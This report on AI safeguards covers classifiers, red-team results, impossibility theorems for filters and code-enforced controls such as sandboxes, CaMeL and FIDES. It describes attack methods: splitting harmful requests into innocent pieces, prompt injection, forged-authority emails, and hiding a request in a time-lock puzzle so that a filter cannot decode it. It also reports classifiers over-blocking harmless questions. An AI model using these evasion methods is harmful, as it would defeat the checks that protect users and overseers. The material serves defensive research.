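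The benefit is easiest to see in hacking. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on a version of the Firefox browser with known flaws. Anthropic did not report such results for Fable 5.1, because Fable 5.1's classifiers fire on all these tests and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. The safeguards limit an attacker to the hacking ability of Opus 4.8, which is lower than that of Mythos 5.1 but still gives the attacker some help.

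Classifiers also block harmless requests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to hacking. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, one reporter triggered a downgrade by asking "What is protein?"

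Understanding AI also describes a dispute about whether users should know when a safeguard has acted. Anthropic first planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to requests that seemed aimed at building a frontier language model, without telling the user. After an outcry, it decided to hand such requests to Opus 4.8 openly. Silent degradation gives attackers less feedback, but it also prevents honest researchers from knowing whether a bad answer was weakened deliberately.

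Several outside teams attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards before release. In about 74 hours and 6,500 requests, Trajectory Labs got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, it got one by splitting the work into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. A classifier that judges each request separately can do little to stop this, since each piece is harmless. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards on the 5.2 models also look for patterns across several requests.

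Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions in chat and got useful information on two, both dual-use. Anthropic says it has found no critical jailbreak of Fable, meaning one that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks and adds a lot to what an attacker could already do. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company also disputes a hacker's claim to have broken Fable 5 soon after launch.

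False alarms have both increased and decreased. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 then cut cybersecurity false alarms by 60%, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

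Fewer blocks can mean that the classifier has become more accurate, that the company now permits more, or that it has raised the threshold for blocking and accepts more misses. Part of Fable 5.1's improvement came from a policy change. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes Anthropic's explanation that users may now search for software vulnerabilities but may not write exploits for them.

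For that release, Anthropic also ran the same automated attacker against both versions, allowing it 400 calls per run, and found them about equally robust. The claim about Fable 5.2 needs a similar test, because a 55% drop in blocked requests is good for users but is little evidence of robustness to attackers.

### Agents with the safeguards on and off

Protecting an agent from prompt injection takes different classifiers from those that look for dangerous topics such as weapons and hacking. Anthropic runs probes on the results of tool calls to detect text that resembles a planted instruction. Auto mode also checks the agent's own tool calls, so an attack has to get past both the probes and this check.

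The table compares attack success with and without these safeguards. The figures come from Anthropic's tests, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6.

| Agent | What the rate counts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 in a browser | Attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8 writing code | Attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Fable 5.1 in a browser | Attempts | 2.64% | 0% |
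| Fable 5.1 writing code, older attacker | Attempts | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Fable 5.1 writing code, stronger attacker | Attempts | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5.1 controlling a screen | Attempts | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Opus 4.6 controlling a screen | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The safeguards stopped more than 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Opus 4.8 in the browser. They seem to have had little effect when Opus 4.6 was controlling a screen.

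Much of this difference comes from how the results are counted. The Opus 4.6 figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in its later screen tests, so the safeguards probably protected three scenarios. The benefit is hard to measure with so few scenarios.

Allowing 200 attempts also affects the results. Safeguards cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but it still broke 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. A classifier that stops most attempts greatly reduces the risk from an attacker who gets one try but does little to stop one who gets hundreds.

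The safeguards also differ between the rows. In Fable 5.1's browser test, Anthropic switched on auto mode, which checks tool calls, while the coding and screen tests used only the probes. The browser attacks were less tailored because Anthropic reused ones it had developed against the older Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1's screen result had almost no room to improve, since only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded in the first place.

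The type of task probably matters too, although these tests don't isolate it. Code projects are full of legitimate commands and instructions, so planted ones stand out less than they would on a news page. A check on tool calls should likewise work best when the harmful action looks out of place, as when an agent summarising a web page suddenly emails a file. An improper refund at the shop would not stand out this way.

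A company that builds its own agent may not get these safeguards. VentureBeat notes that the 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products and that the model comes without the safeguards through the API. The company should assume the figures in the "off" column apply until it has added its own safeguards.

### When one safeguard weakens another

In the coding tests, the cybersecurity classifier that keeps users from hacking with Fable 5.1 had the unwelcome side effect of moving the agent to Opus 4.8, a model that is easier to hijack. In the older attacker's test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The stronger attacker also succeeded only on requests sent to Opus 4.8, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered.

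The comparison isn't quite fair to Opus 4.8, because the classifier chose which requests Opus received, and those may have contained the more dangerous attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where Fable 5.1 handed over fewer requests, the two models did equally well.

The same effect changed the published score for Opus 5. The older attacker's success rate rose from the 0.56% that Anthropic first published to 2.68% in later tests, which were the first to include fallbacks. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests in those tests. Most of the increase probably comes from the fallback, so the earlier score understated the attacker's success rate against the product as sold.

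### Classifiers for other companies' agents

A company can add a third-party classifier, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields or Meta's LlamaFirewall. LlamaFirewall combines PromptGuard 2, which classifies incoming text, with a component that audits the agent's behaviour. In Meta's test on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the two together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

Meta ran this test on its own product, using a fixed list of attacks. Independent tests have found classifiers much less effective. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues mostly got past all four classifiers they tested. Those attacks used more information than a person planting text in a document would have, so the shop's rate would probably fall between Meta's figure and that of Nasr and colleagues.

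A shop can measure false alarms by running the classifier on its own mail for a month without letting it block anything, then counting the honest emails it would have stopped. Cunningham and colleagues also ran theirs on real traffic without blocking before relying on their refusal figure. If the shop receives 10,000 emails a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would hold up 100 honest emails daily, while 0.05% would hold up five, few enough for an employee to read.

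## Theorems on what models and filters cannot guarantee

Every safeguard in these experiments let some attacks through or stopped some honest users. Developers keep lowering both rates, and researchers have asked whether any amount of engineering could bring them to zero. Their theorems depend on assumptions that real products may not meet. Several of the theorems also prove only that a failing input exists, which matters little if no attacker could find it with realistic resources.

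### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the badly behaved generator has a small weight, α, which safety training reduces. Each sentence of a prompt then shifts weight towards whichever generator was more likely to have produced it.

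If a typical sentence from the bad generator is e^β times more likely to come from it than from the good one, n such sentences multiply the odds of bad behaviour by about e^(βn). Suppose the starting odds, α, are one in a million and β is 3. Each sentence multiplies the odds by about 20, so five sentences raise them to about three to one. If training made the behaviour another thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only two or three more sentences.

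By the theorem, if α is above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad generator. A system prompt helps only by making the attack longer, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Refusals during a conversation also lengthen the attack, because they add well-behaved text to the context window.

Assuming a mixture is harmless, since any model can be written as one. The stronger assumptions are that the bad generator misbehaves after every possible prompt and that the two generators stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets. Nobody can extract the bad generator from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used that as a stand-in. Prompting the original model with text sampled from the copy made it disagreeable after about three sentences, and adding the default system prompt delayed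 this by about one sentence.

An attacker with the weights can therefore find such prompts easily, at least for eliciting disagreeable opinions from a 2023 model. Without the weights, the attacker needs a good substitute from elsewhere. Adversarial training may also reduce β, because after a model has been trained on many manipulative messages followed by good replies, manipulation is a weaker sign that bad behaviour comes next. That would lengthen the attack but not rule it out.

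The theorem does not cover behaviour that training removes completely. This exception does not help the shop, because its agent must be able to issue refunds to do its job.

### Judging every output correctly

A perfect filter would block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists only when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can determine in finite time whether any given text breaks it.

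A filter can always determine whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no filter can always determine whether a program would delete the customer records. Any program that leaves the records alone can be given a last line that deletes them. The new program then deletes the records if and only if the original one finishes. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

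For an undecidable policy, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts, but these could all be texts that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. Real products also limit output length, so the number of possible texts is finite and a correct list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, although nobody could write it out.

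Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove similar results for agents that can run any code. They imagine an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program finishes. With limits on memory and running time, this can always be computed, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect that no method can solve it quickly in general.

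They also prove that individually safe agents can be unsafe together. In the shop, one agent might be able to read customer records but not send email, while another can send email but not read the records. If the two can message each other, together they can leak a customer's address.

These results matter most for coding agents, which can run arbitrary programs. A refund agent needs only a handful of fixed tools, so the shop can forbid everything else. This also blocks harmless programs, but a refund desk does not need them. Amer and colleagues also prove that software which observes every action and can stop it can enforce a ban on named actions exactly. The software only has to recognise a forbidden action when the agent attempts it, not predict what the agent will do.

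### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter usually has to use much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that an attacker can exploit this gap for some models. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that is quick to create but takes a long computation to solve.

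In one such puzzle, the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number n, and repeats this t times. Someone who knows the two prime factors of n can calculate the answer directly. Everyone else has to do the t steps in order, and extra computers do not help.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request into a string of random-looking digits, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The attacker then has a text generator write an innocent-looking prompt, using the digits instead of random numbers to choose each word. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that cannot run the t steps needed to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

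The cryptographic assumption is reasonable, and the speed gap is real. The model is more doubtful, because Ball and colleagues construct it specially to look for hidden puzzles and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a filtering method that works for every possible model, but a filter may still work well for a particular one.

Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, as when a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain allowed a theft of over $60 million in 2016. But those contracts contained the flaw, whereas the proof does not identify a deployed model that decodes puzzles. A buyer has more reason to worry about a model from an untrusted source. Ball and colleagues prove that if such a model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with far more computing power than the model can fail.

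Milder versions of the attack do occur. The scattered requests and code words that got past Anthropic's older classifiers also relied on the model to do decoding that the filter did not. The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not apply to Anthropic's newer probe.

A companion theorem covers filters on the model's replies, including filters that run longer than the model. It concerns harm that is hard to recognise from the text, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. An improper refund is much easier to recognise, because checking the amount and the approval record is enough.

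### Wrappers that rewrite prompts

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt before the model receives it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a defence cannot simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity), and make every result safe. A computer has checked the proof, so any doubt concerns how well it fits real defences.

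In a simple example, prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, where a prompt's position is its risk score and any score below 0.5 is safe. The wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49 and 0.499. Because it has to treat similar prompts similarly, it also leaves the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt's score is not below 0.5.

So far this proves only that a borderline prompt gets through, and a company could set the threshold low enough for borderline prompts to be harmless. A stronger theorem shows that a region of clearly unsafe prompts also gets through, but it holds only if risk rises steeply in some direction while the wrapper moves prompts in a direction where risk changes slowly. If risk changes at the same rate in every direction, the theorem does not show that such a region exists.

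The proof does not cover most filters because they are not continuous. A classifier that passes a prompt scored 0.499 and blocks one scored 0.5 makes the sudden jump that the proof rules out. Bhatt and colleagues at first name input classifiers among the defences the proof covers, but they later exempt discrete classifiers and blocklists, along with output filters, safety training and human review.

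Prompts also consist of separate tokens, so they do not form a continuous line. Bhatt and colleagues address this with a version for finite sets of prompts. It shows that a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns every unsafe prompt into a safe one must map at least two different prompts to the same one. This is hardly a limitation, since the wrapper is meant to replace attacks with harmless prompts.

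The paper's experiment shows how much the theorem depends on continuity. It mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to 82 kinds of prompt, 66 of them unsafe, on a grid and simulated wrappers that make prompts jump from one square to another. A wrapper that could move a prompt by one square left 55 kinds unsafe, while one that could move it by eight left none. On an earlier map of GPT-5-Mini, no score exceeded the threshold of 0.5, so there was nothing unsafe for the theorem to apply to.

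### Claims that the agent cannot check

More computing cannot solve the problem of an email that falsely says a manager approved a refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse this problem using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether information should flow depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender shares it. For example, the shop's agent may give a customer's address to the courier but not to a stranger claiming to be the courier. The email's false claim of approval misrepresents the terms on which the sender shares the information.

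One theorem compares a case where the manager really approved a $400 refund with a case where the customer invented the approval. If the agent has exactly the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both. It then has a chance p of paying the liar and a chance 1 − p of refusing the honest customer. These chances add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A more capable model does no better, because its information is still the same in both cases.

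The attack also takes little effort. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, the attacking model's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked unchanged on three other models 63% to 93% of the time. Meta's Prompt Guard classifiers were only slightly better or slightly worse than chance at separating emails that falsely claimed authority from nearly identical ones that did not.

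The theorem does not establish how often an agent faces two such situations, which depends on what the agent can verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect them to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but note that a trusted check, such as the shop's approval records, removes the ambiguity. Other claims are harder to check. For example, an email might say that an important client will leave unless the agent replies today, and there may be no database to confirm it.

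### Harmless questions with a harmful sum

An attacker may not need to ask for anything forbidden to get harmful information. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) had a small model break a harmful question into harmless ones, send them to a larger model behind a filter, and combine the answers.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry and measured how much the answers raised the small attacking model's confidence in the correct choice. A rise in confidence from p₁ to p₂ counts as a leak of p₂ × log(p₂/p₁). With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 90% gives a leak of about 1.15. When the attacker was a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, splitting the biology questions produced an average leak of 0.95, against 0.43 for an automated jailbreak method, and the filter flagged less than a third as many messages. In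 chemistry the averages were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance.

The theorems apply when a provider guarantees a cap on the expected leak. Leaks from separate answers can add up, so protection against a long series of questions requires a very low cap on each answer. Glukhov and colleagues describe a defence that meets the cap by returning a blank answer at random. If a full answer could leak up to 1 unit and the cap is 0.1, the defence gives the real answer only 10% of the time, so honest users lose 90% of the value of those answers. A more general theorem limits how much honest users can learn under any defence with such a cap when their questions are close to the forbidden subject.

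A small model is enough to find the questions. The testers who got an exploit by splitting the work between Fable 5.1 and a weaker model used the same principle. The size of the trade-off is less certain, because the cap depends on what the provider assumes attackers already know, and because choosing the right answer in a quiz is very different from building a weapon.

In the shop example, three $90 refunds would be this kind of attack, but the payment software can add them up. Tracking how much someone has learned is much harder, especially if they use several accounts.

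### When a low failure rate is enough

None of these theorems sets a minimum failure rate for a product in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the assumed attacker, instead of requiring that the system never fail.

Suppose the shop receives 20 dishonest emails a day and each has a 0.2% chance of winning a $400 refund. The expected loss is $16 a day, which may well be less than paying staff to read every email. But an attacker who finds an email that works will send it again, and 50 copies from 50 accounts could cost the shop $20,000 overnight. A low failure rate is therefore good enough when each failure is cheap and the shop can quickly notice repeated attacks, but it is poor protection for information about a dangerous pathogen, where a single failure may be irreversible.

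Tolerating some errors can also be safer than blocking more. Amer and colleagues point out that a strict filter may withhold a warning or a remedy. For example, a filter that blocked everything about toxic gases would also block advice against mixing bleach with other cleaning products.

### Controls outside the theorems

The shop's payment check falls outside all these limits because it does not have to judge what the model has read or written.

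Human approval does not necessarily avoid these limits. Bhatt and colleagues exempt it from their theorem, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument applies to people as well as models. A manager who decides on a refund by reading only the customer's email has the same information as the agent and faces the same trade-off. To do better, the manager needs information the customer could not have written, such as the delivery record or confirmation from the colleague who supposedly agreed.

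## Rules enforced in code outside the model: designs, proofs and tests

Engineers can build controls like the shop's payment check in four main ways. They can limit which tools the agent has, check every tool call against a policy, isolate the agent's program from files and the network, or track where each piece of data came from. Designs later in this list give stronger protection but take more work to build.

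### Limited permissions

The simplest control is to leave out a tool. If the refund agent has no way to read the whole customer database, no email can make it do so. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs.

The set of tools can also change from task to task. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent whose model starts with a single tool that can only load groups of other tools. If the task is to summarise a document, the model may load none, and an attacker who hijacks it then has no loaded tools to misuse. But the model chooses what to load, so a hijacked model could presumably load more. Fokou's helper agents avoid this problem because the software fixes each helper's tools when it creates the helper.

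Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft tested a similar idea on AgentDojo in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They had a model discard the tools a task did not need before the agent read any outside text, and successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. An attack can still work if it needs only tools the task also needs, such as the refund tool in the shop.

### A policy check on every tool call

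A policy check lets the agent keep the refund tool but limits how the agent can use it. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. To find out how many rules these guardrails can enforce, the researchers asked whether program code could check each requirement in the policies of three test suites for agents.

| Agent | Requirements that code can check | Share |
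|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| All three | 93 of 126 | 74% |

The medical test suite had no policy, so Hong and colleagues had language models write one. If that policy is excluded, the share of rules that code can enforce rises to 59 of 69, or 86%. They call their estimate conservative because somebody might invent checks that they did not consider. But the figure may be too high for an ordinary company. Only five of the 80 agent safety benchmarks they reviewed had general rules precise enough to verify, and the airline and car policies come from those five. The share would be much lower for a company handbook with instructions like "be reasonable about late returns".

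Software can enforce 88 of the 93 checkable rules simply by validating a tool's inputs, requiring a particular format, asking the user to confirm, or sending a fixed reply. For the other five, it must track the order of actions or the flow of data.

Code could not enforce rules about tone, bans on inventing facts, some requirements to follow set procedures, or rules that call for common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and a program cannot decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this, but the rule would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

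They then ran the agents with the full policy in the system prompt, both with and without the code checks.

| Test | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks → with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |

With the checks on, the violation rate was zero in every row by design, because the software rejects any call that breaks a rule it checks. The completion rates are more informative. They rose in every test, although the rise on the airline tasks could be due to chance, and GPT-5's rise amounts to one task in 50. Hong and colleagues think the checks help because an agent whose call fails gets an error message explaining why and can try something else.

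The checks also have a weakness that the zero violation rate does not reflect. In the airline test, the software confirms that a customer owns a ticket by comparing the ticket's owner with a customer number that the agent supplies. A hijacked agent could pass this check by supplying the owner's number. The checks on six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical ones need extra inputs from the agent.

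Progent is another such system, in which a language model writes the rules for each task and ordinary code enforces them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested it on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. An attack written to mislead the rule-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time. That last result is weak evidence that Progent resists such attacks, because the researchers tried only one handwritten attack, and its disguise probably also made the agent less likely to obey it. They also work for a company that builds security tools on this approach.

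*AutoDojo* by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) is a tougher test, in which an automated attacker revises its attacks knowing only whether each earlier one worked. Five defences almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on a GPT-4o mini agent. The automated attacker raised the attack success rate against four of them, in one case from 0% to 28%, but not against the fifth, Progent.

In a test by Narisetty and colleagues, an agent under attack completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and Progent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Hong and colleagues wrote their rules by hand for agents with a fixed job, which may explain why their checks did not reduce the number of tasks their agents completed.

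### Isolation from files and the network

A policy check covers only the calls that pass through it. If the refund agent can run programs, one of those programs might contact the payment company directly. Isolation prevents this by running the agent in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks access to files and network addresses outside set boundaries.

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent can work inside the sandbox without asking permission, which cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandbox software can also have vulnerabilities.

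Fokou's OpenParallax, which implements the Parallax design, runs the model in a process that cannot open files, reach the network or run tools. That process can only send proposals to a separate process, which checks each one and carries out those that pass. The second process also saves a copy of a file before overwriting or deleting it so that a user can restore the file, but it cannot undo a sent email or a payment.

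Fokou used an assume-compromise test on this boundary. In early trials, three models refused every attack with the protection on or off, so those trials could not be used to measure its effect. The test program therefore skipped the model and sent 280 harmful and 50 ordinary tool calls straight to the checking process.

| Setting | Harmful calls blocked | Ordinary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
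| Strict | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 (36%) |

These scores probably overstate how well the rules would handle new attacks. Testing revealed gaps in the first set of rules, such as missing protection for password files, and Fokou closed them before recording the final results, so the score covers attacks that helped shape the rules. Zero false alarms in 50 calls is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

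Fixed policy rules also accounted for only 43 (15%) of the 280 blocked attacks in Fokou's breakdown. A stage that combines text patterns with a classifier blocked 163, a language model acting as a judge blocked 73, and a simulated human reviewer blocked one. All three attacks that succeeded in the default setting did so because the language model misjudged them.

The classifier stage, which Fokou describes as deterministic, always gives the same answer to the same input, but that answer can be wrong. The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false alarms in the strict setting. Parallax guarantees that every action must pass checks the model cannot tamper with, but most of those checks can still make mistakes, so a buyer should ask how much of a 98.9% block rate comes from fixed rules.

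### Tracking where data came from

Even an isolated agent with a policy check can send money to the wrong account, because the check covers the account number but not its source. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling each piece of data and updating the labels as software combines the data.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual labels. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records how secret it is or who may read it. Combined data carries the restrictions of all its sources. For example, a reply based on a trusted order record and an untrusted customer email is untrusted. If the customer and the courier may read an address, and the customer and the accountant may read a payment record, only the customer may read a text that contains both.

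Labels are hard to use with language models because anything in the context window may influence anything the model writes. Once the refund agent has read one email, the software must treat all its later output as untrusted, so a rule that only trusted output may trigger a payment would block every refund. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

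### CaMeL on the refund agent

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. A planner with tools sees only the trusted request, while a reader without tools handles untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduced CaMeL, adds a program and a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains the design using an email assistant in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

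At the shop, an employee might ask the agent to refund the damaged item that a customer reported in the latest email about an order. CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. The planner reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It does not see the customer's email.
2. The planner writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. The program fetches the email, asks the reader which item is damaged, looks up the price and the customer's card in the order record, and calls the refund tool.
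3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from outside the shop.
4. The reader receives the email and the question. It has no tools and can return only an item number.
5. The interpreter tags the item number as derived from the email. It then looks up the price and the card, and records that the price depends on the item number.
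6. Before calling the refund tool, the interpreter checks the shop's policy. The policy might require that the card come from the order record and that any refund above $100 have an approval record. If the check fails, the interpreter stops or asks the employee.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to send $400 to another account. The planner never reads the email, so the program contains no such step, and the reader has no tool for making payments.

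The tags matter if the program asks the reader to find the card number in the email. The hidden instruction could then make the reader return the attacker's card number, and a valid refund would go to the wrong person. The DeepMind researchers found this flaw in Willison's original design. In CaMeL, a tag would show that the card number came from the email, and the policy would reject it.

The reader can still return the wrong item number. If the order contains a $20 mug and a $95 lamp, a planted instruction might get the customer a refund for the lamp. That refund would go to the right card and stay under the limit, so the policy would allow it.

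### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first, control-flow integrity, means the agent's actions stay within a plan determined only by trusted information. The second is that the software enforces the security policy on every tool call.

Control-flow integrity holds because the planner writes the program before any untrusted text arrives, and the interpreter runs nothing else. Untrusted text can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program issues a refund when a customer's email reports damage and sends a refusal otherwise, a customer who lies about the damage gets the refund.

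The guarantee holds only if the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the interpreter works correctly, and someone has written the right policy and labelled the data properly.

The person giving the instructions must also be trustworthy. If an employee pastes a customer's malicious email into the request, the attacker's text reaches the planner. If customers talk to the agent directly, the planner takes instructions from the people the shop wants to guard against, and only the permissions and the policy still protect the shop. CaMeL therefore suits an assistant for the shop's staff much better than a public chatbot.

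An attacker who can see whether a step ran, or whether the program stopped with an error, can also sometimes infer a secret value that the program never sent out. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system.

CaMeL's guarantee does not carry over when agents give each other instructions. Suppose CaMeL separately protects two of the shop's agents, one that reads emails and one that makes payments. If the email agent copies text from an email into its instruction to the payment agent, the payment agent's planner will treat that text as trusted.

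Peters-Gill and colleagues carried out such an attack on a system of three agents. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a source of untrusted data can break control-flow integrity. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, co-wrote the paper.

The fix gives each agent two separate inputs. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data that the receiving planner cannot see. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with the fix. The experiment is a weak test for the newest models because it used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL.

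### The tasks that CaMeL loses

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. The undefended system completed 84%, and CaMeL processed about 2.8 times as many tokens as that system.

The loss is larger in newer tests on harder work. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave groups of agents 112 multi-step professional tasks. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The fix for groups of agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. These runs had no security policies switched on, so a real deployment would probably fail more tasks when its policies blocked legitimate steps.

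Much of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's planner has to write code for tool output it has not seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format. The researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool before the agents performed reasonably. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that, in a separate run, CaMeL's official code was significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter text.

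Some tasks do not fit the design. If an employee asks the agent to do whatever a customer's email requests, the planner cannot write a program without knowing what the email says. An agent that follows instructions in an email also cannot easily distinguish planted instructions from real ones. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on the agents they tested succeeded much more often on tasks like this than on tasks where the user had named the action.

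### Microsoft's FIDES

The planner in FIDES works step by step, like an ordinary agent, instead of writing the whole program in advance. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the planner's context window, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model without tools answer a question about its contents.

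Sometimes the planner needs the isolated model's answer before it can choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a short list, and then show the planner the answer. In the shop, the planner could learn whether an email asks for a refund without reading the email. An attacker could change that answer but could not use it to deliver an instruction.

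FIDES can enforce two policies before each tool call. An action with real consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it, and data may be sent only through a channel whose readers are all allowed to see it.

Costa and colleagues show that their method of tracking labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Under this property, if the agent performs the same sequence of operations on two databases that differ only in their secrets, everything an outsider can observe is the same. They assume that the user, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

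Explicit secrecy does not prevent leaks through the agent's choice of operations. If the agent alerts the courier only when an order contains medicine, the courier can infer from an alert that the order contains medicine. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because a stronger property would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

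| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
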